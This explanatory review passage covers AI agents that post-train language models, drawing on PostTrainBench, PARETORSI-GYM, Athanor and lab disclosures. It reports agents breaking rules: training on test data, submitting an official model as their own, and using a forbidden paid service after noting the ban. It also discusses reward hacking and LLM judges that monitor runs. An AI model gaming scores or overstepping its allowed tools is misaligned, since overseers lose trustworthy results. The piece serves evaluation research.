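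Agents also broke other rules. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after its models kept producing garbled text, it used the service anyway. The researchers suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

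Some of this may have been accidental. The part of BFCL's public dataset labelled "train" contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to detect this. Accidental cheating affects the score in the same way as deliberate cheating.

Suppose a model can answer 30% of graduate-level science questions. If it memorises the answers to a fifth of the test, its expected score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%

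The model still answers only 30% of new questions correctly, though its higher score looks like an ordinary improvement. A developer who looked only at the score would prefer this model to an honestly trained one that scored 40%, and would choose the same kind of data again. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) concludes that reward hacking can be judged only from the record of how an agent obtained its score. In HackBench, the paper's own test, a monitoring model receives the full record of a run and must identify which commands were used to cheat.

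PostTrainBench uses a similar check. Another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run and decides whether the run trained on test data or submitted a forbidden model. If so, the run receives the untrained model's score. Eight of Opus 4.6's twelve violations were on HumanEval, where it had only twelve runs, so this penalty probably explains part of its poor result on that benchmark.

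Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss violations or report false ones. Its instructions cover test data and forbidden models, but not the use of a paid service to generate data. The judge also belongs to the same family as several of the agents it checks, and models tend to be lenient towards their own mistakes.

The line between legitimate preparation and contamination is also unclear. Under the judge's instructions, an agent may view test questions but not train on them. Yet PostTrainBench counts it as contamination when an agent studies the questions its model got wrong and writes training data to fix those failures. A good teacher does something similar after a mock exam, but here it's a problem because the final exam has the same questions.

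Explicit rules seem to prevent some cheating. In preliminary experiments for *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers removed the four PostTrainBench rules that forbid specific shortcuts, and agents cheated in four of five runs. Later systems also keep better records. One, described in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), stores a digital fingerprint of every data source so that researchers can check what a model trained on.

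Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, because Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations, which weakens this argument. More capable agents may be able to cheat in more sophisticated ways, but these results don't show that they cheat more often.

### Several subjects at once

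An assistant needs many skills, so training that improves one at the expense of another may not be worthwhile. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had agents choose data for five areas at once: mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. In each of five rounds, the agent searches Hugging Face for datasets, selects up to 40,000 examples and sets the learning rate and a few other hyperparameters. A program then fine-tunes the model for one pass over the examples and returns its scores on five proxy tests. The final evaluation uses different questions, which the agent never sees. A filter rejects training examples that share a run of 13 words or tokens with the proxy tests or the final evaluation.

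The strongest agent was Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. The table shows one of its runs, on a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral. It gives the change from the starting model on the final tests, in percentage points:

| Round | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +10.0 |
| 2 | +3.8 | +2.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 | +11.8 |
| 3 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.4 |
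| 4 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +16.7 | +2.0 | +12.1 |
| 5 | −1.8 | −0.5 | +11.3 | +3.0 | +11.3 |

Round 2 made the model worse at medicine, so the agent went back to the model from round 1 and rebuilt the medical training data. Round 3 then improved the model in every subject, although only the gains in medicine and code were clearly larger than chance. Part of the gain in medicine came from the model learning to end its answers with the letter of an option. The agent kept going after round 3 and lost the gain in mathematics.

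Overall, scores fell most in mathematics. Claude Code and Codex each worked on three base models, and in all six cases the final model was on average worse at mathematics than the starting model, by 0.2 to 6.7 points. This was at least partly because the agents chose their data poorly. In one run, Claude Code chose short solutions because more of them fitted into its budget of 15 million tokens, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 20.1 points. In the next round it went back to the base model and used long worked solutions instead. Accuracy rose above its starting level with a seventh as many examples. A model can therefore improve in one subject without getting worse in another, but the token limit favoured short solutions, which made mathematics worse.

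The proxy scores were useful for deciding when to stop. With Claude Code, final test scores rose by an average of 2.3 points at the round with the best average proxy score, compared with about 1.0 at the last round. At the round with the best proxy score, final test scores rose by 0.6 points with Codex and fell by 0.3 with CheetahClaw, an open-source program running a DeepSeek model.

The proxy scores rarely identified the best round for each subject. In 43 of 45 combinations of agent, base model and subject, another round did better on the final test, by 2.0 points on average. Chance could explain much of this difference, because scores typically varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of one to three points. Even if all five rounds were equally good, the highest-scoring one would beat a randomly chosen one by 1.16 standard deviations on average, or about 1.2 to 3.5 points.

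The agents made these choices with little knowledge of the data. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent saw short previews and summary statistics but didn't open a single complete example. Each agent also tended to reuse the same datasets. Two runs of the same agent shared 24% of the datasets that either run used, compared with 7% for runs of different agents. The overlap was no higher when both runs trained the same base model, so the choice of datasets seems to depend more on the agent than on the base model.

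Wang and colleagues also had a person decide which of the agent's examples to keep. They conclude that people remain crucial, but most of their evidence comes from one result. On the Mistral model, the mathematics score was 65.7% with human selection and 34.6% with the best agent. On the Qwen model, the two approaches had almost equal average scores. Human selection also lowered science scores by 6 to 8 points on both models.

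### Four agents, four days and one general model

Agents can match an official model across several subjects when they have much more time and computing power. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents eight GPUs each and 104 hours to improve the base version of Qwen3-4B. This used about 300 times as many GPU hours as one run of PostTrainBench and cost about $11,800, including fees for the agents. The agents could use public datasets and their own models' output, but they couldn't call or download a stronger model, and nobody gave them research advice.

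The agents could see scores on six tasks. Unknown to them, the researchers had also prepared a second set of six tasks that tested the same abilities with different questions. In the final measurement, the team's model scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Official instruct model | 66.5 | 47.9 |
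| Official reasoning model | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The small leads over the official instruct model are within the margin of error, so the two are level, but their strengths differ. On the hidden tasks, the agents' model was 15 points worse at logic puzzles and 9 points worse at mathematics, but 8 points better at tasks that require a series of actions. The results on the hidden tasks are good evidence that the agents produced a better model and didn't just fit the visible questions.

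The agents combined known methods: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, averaging the weights of several models, and fine-tuning on the models' own best answers. For the last step, a model wrote four answers to each problem, and a program kept the shortest one that a rule-based check marked correct.

One agent also read its model's answers and found that the model often repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most probable next token, the setting used in most of the tests. GRPO didn't fix this, because it generates attempts by choosing tokens partly at random, and such attempts rarely get stuck. The agent therefore made a quarter of the attempts use the most probable token each time. Attempts that got stuck scored zero, so training made them less likely. With this change and a new set of problems, the average score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and the other three agents adopted the method.

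The agents chose their data less carefully. Within the first hour, all four chose the same collection of reasoning examples, which supplied 76% to 87% of the public data in their first mixtures. They looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. Two later attempts with different data did worse. A stronger model had written the reasoning examples, so the result doesn't show what agents could do without one.

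The agents checked the format, length and difficulty of their data, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One noticed that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. Using four agents did little to prevent this, because they were copies of the same model and started with the same preferences.

They were more careful about noisy scores. From the second day, they tested 23 of their best models again, and 19 scored lower on average than the first time. The average drop was 0.4 points, much smaller than the gains from training. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system for post-training a 30-billion-parameter model, with a similar check in each round. Seven agents try different changes, and an eighth repeats the unchanged baseline to measure the noise.

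### What laboratories report and require

AI companies publish much less detail about their own practice. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Anthropic produced this rating itself, using its own models. The figure covers many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how often Claude chooses training data, whether anyone reads what it chooses, or whether its choices lead to better models.

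According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 36.2 on PostTrainBench, so a model can do a good deal of useful training work and still be below this threshold.

Anthropic also has rules for this kind of work in its constitution, a document published in 2026 that describes how Claude should behave. It asks Claude not to influence the training or values of any AI model, including itself, in ways that the people Claude works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. When Claude helps to develop a model, it should follow those people's intentions and not try to preserve its own traits.

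These rules would forbid secretly training on test data, but they describe what Anthropic wants and don't guarantee it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 broke PostTrainBench's explicit rules more often than any other agent. Rules about intentions also can't prevent accidental influence. In one PostTrainBench run, Opus 4.5 wrote health questions and answers and trained Gemma on them. A model trained this way can inherit values from the agent even if the agent follows every instruction.

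Some researchers doubt that such work could lead to runaway self-improvement. In *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an essay for the European Parliament, the computer scientist Peter Bentley rejected the idea that an AI could become super-intelligent by modifying itself. He argued that intelligence increases only in response to new and varied challenges, and that broader abilities need broader tests.

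The experiments with agents partly fit this argument, because people chose the benchmarks and built the scoring systems. But once those tests existed, four agents matched an official model in 104 hours without research advice. Bentley's objection therefore depends on whether AI systems can also create good challenges and tests. Zhou and colleagues propose letting agents build the benchmarks too, but warn that this would need its own checks against contamination and against agents that learn to tailor their work to the evaluator.
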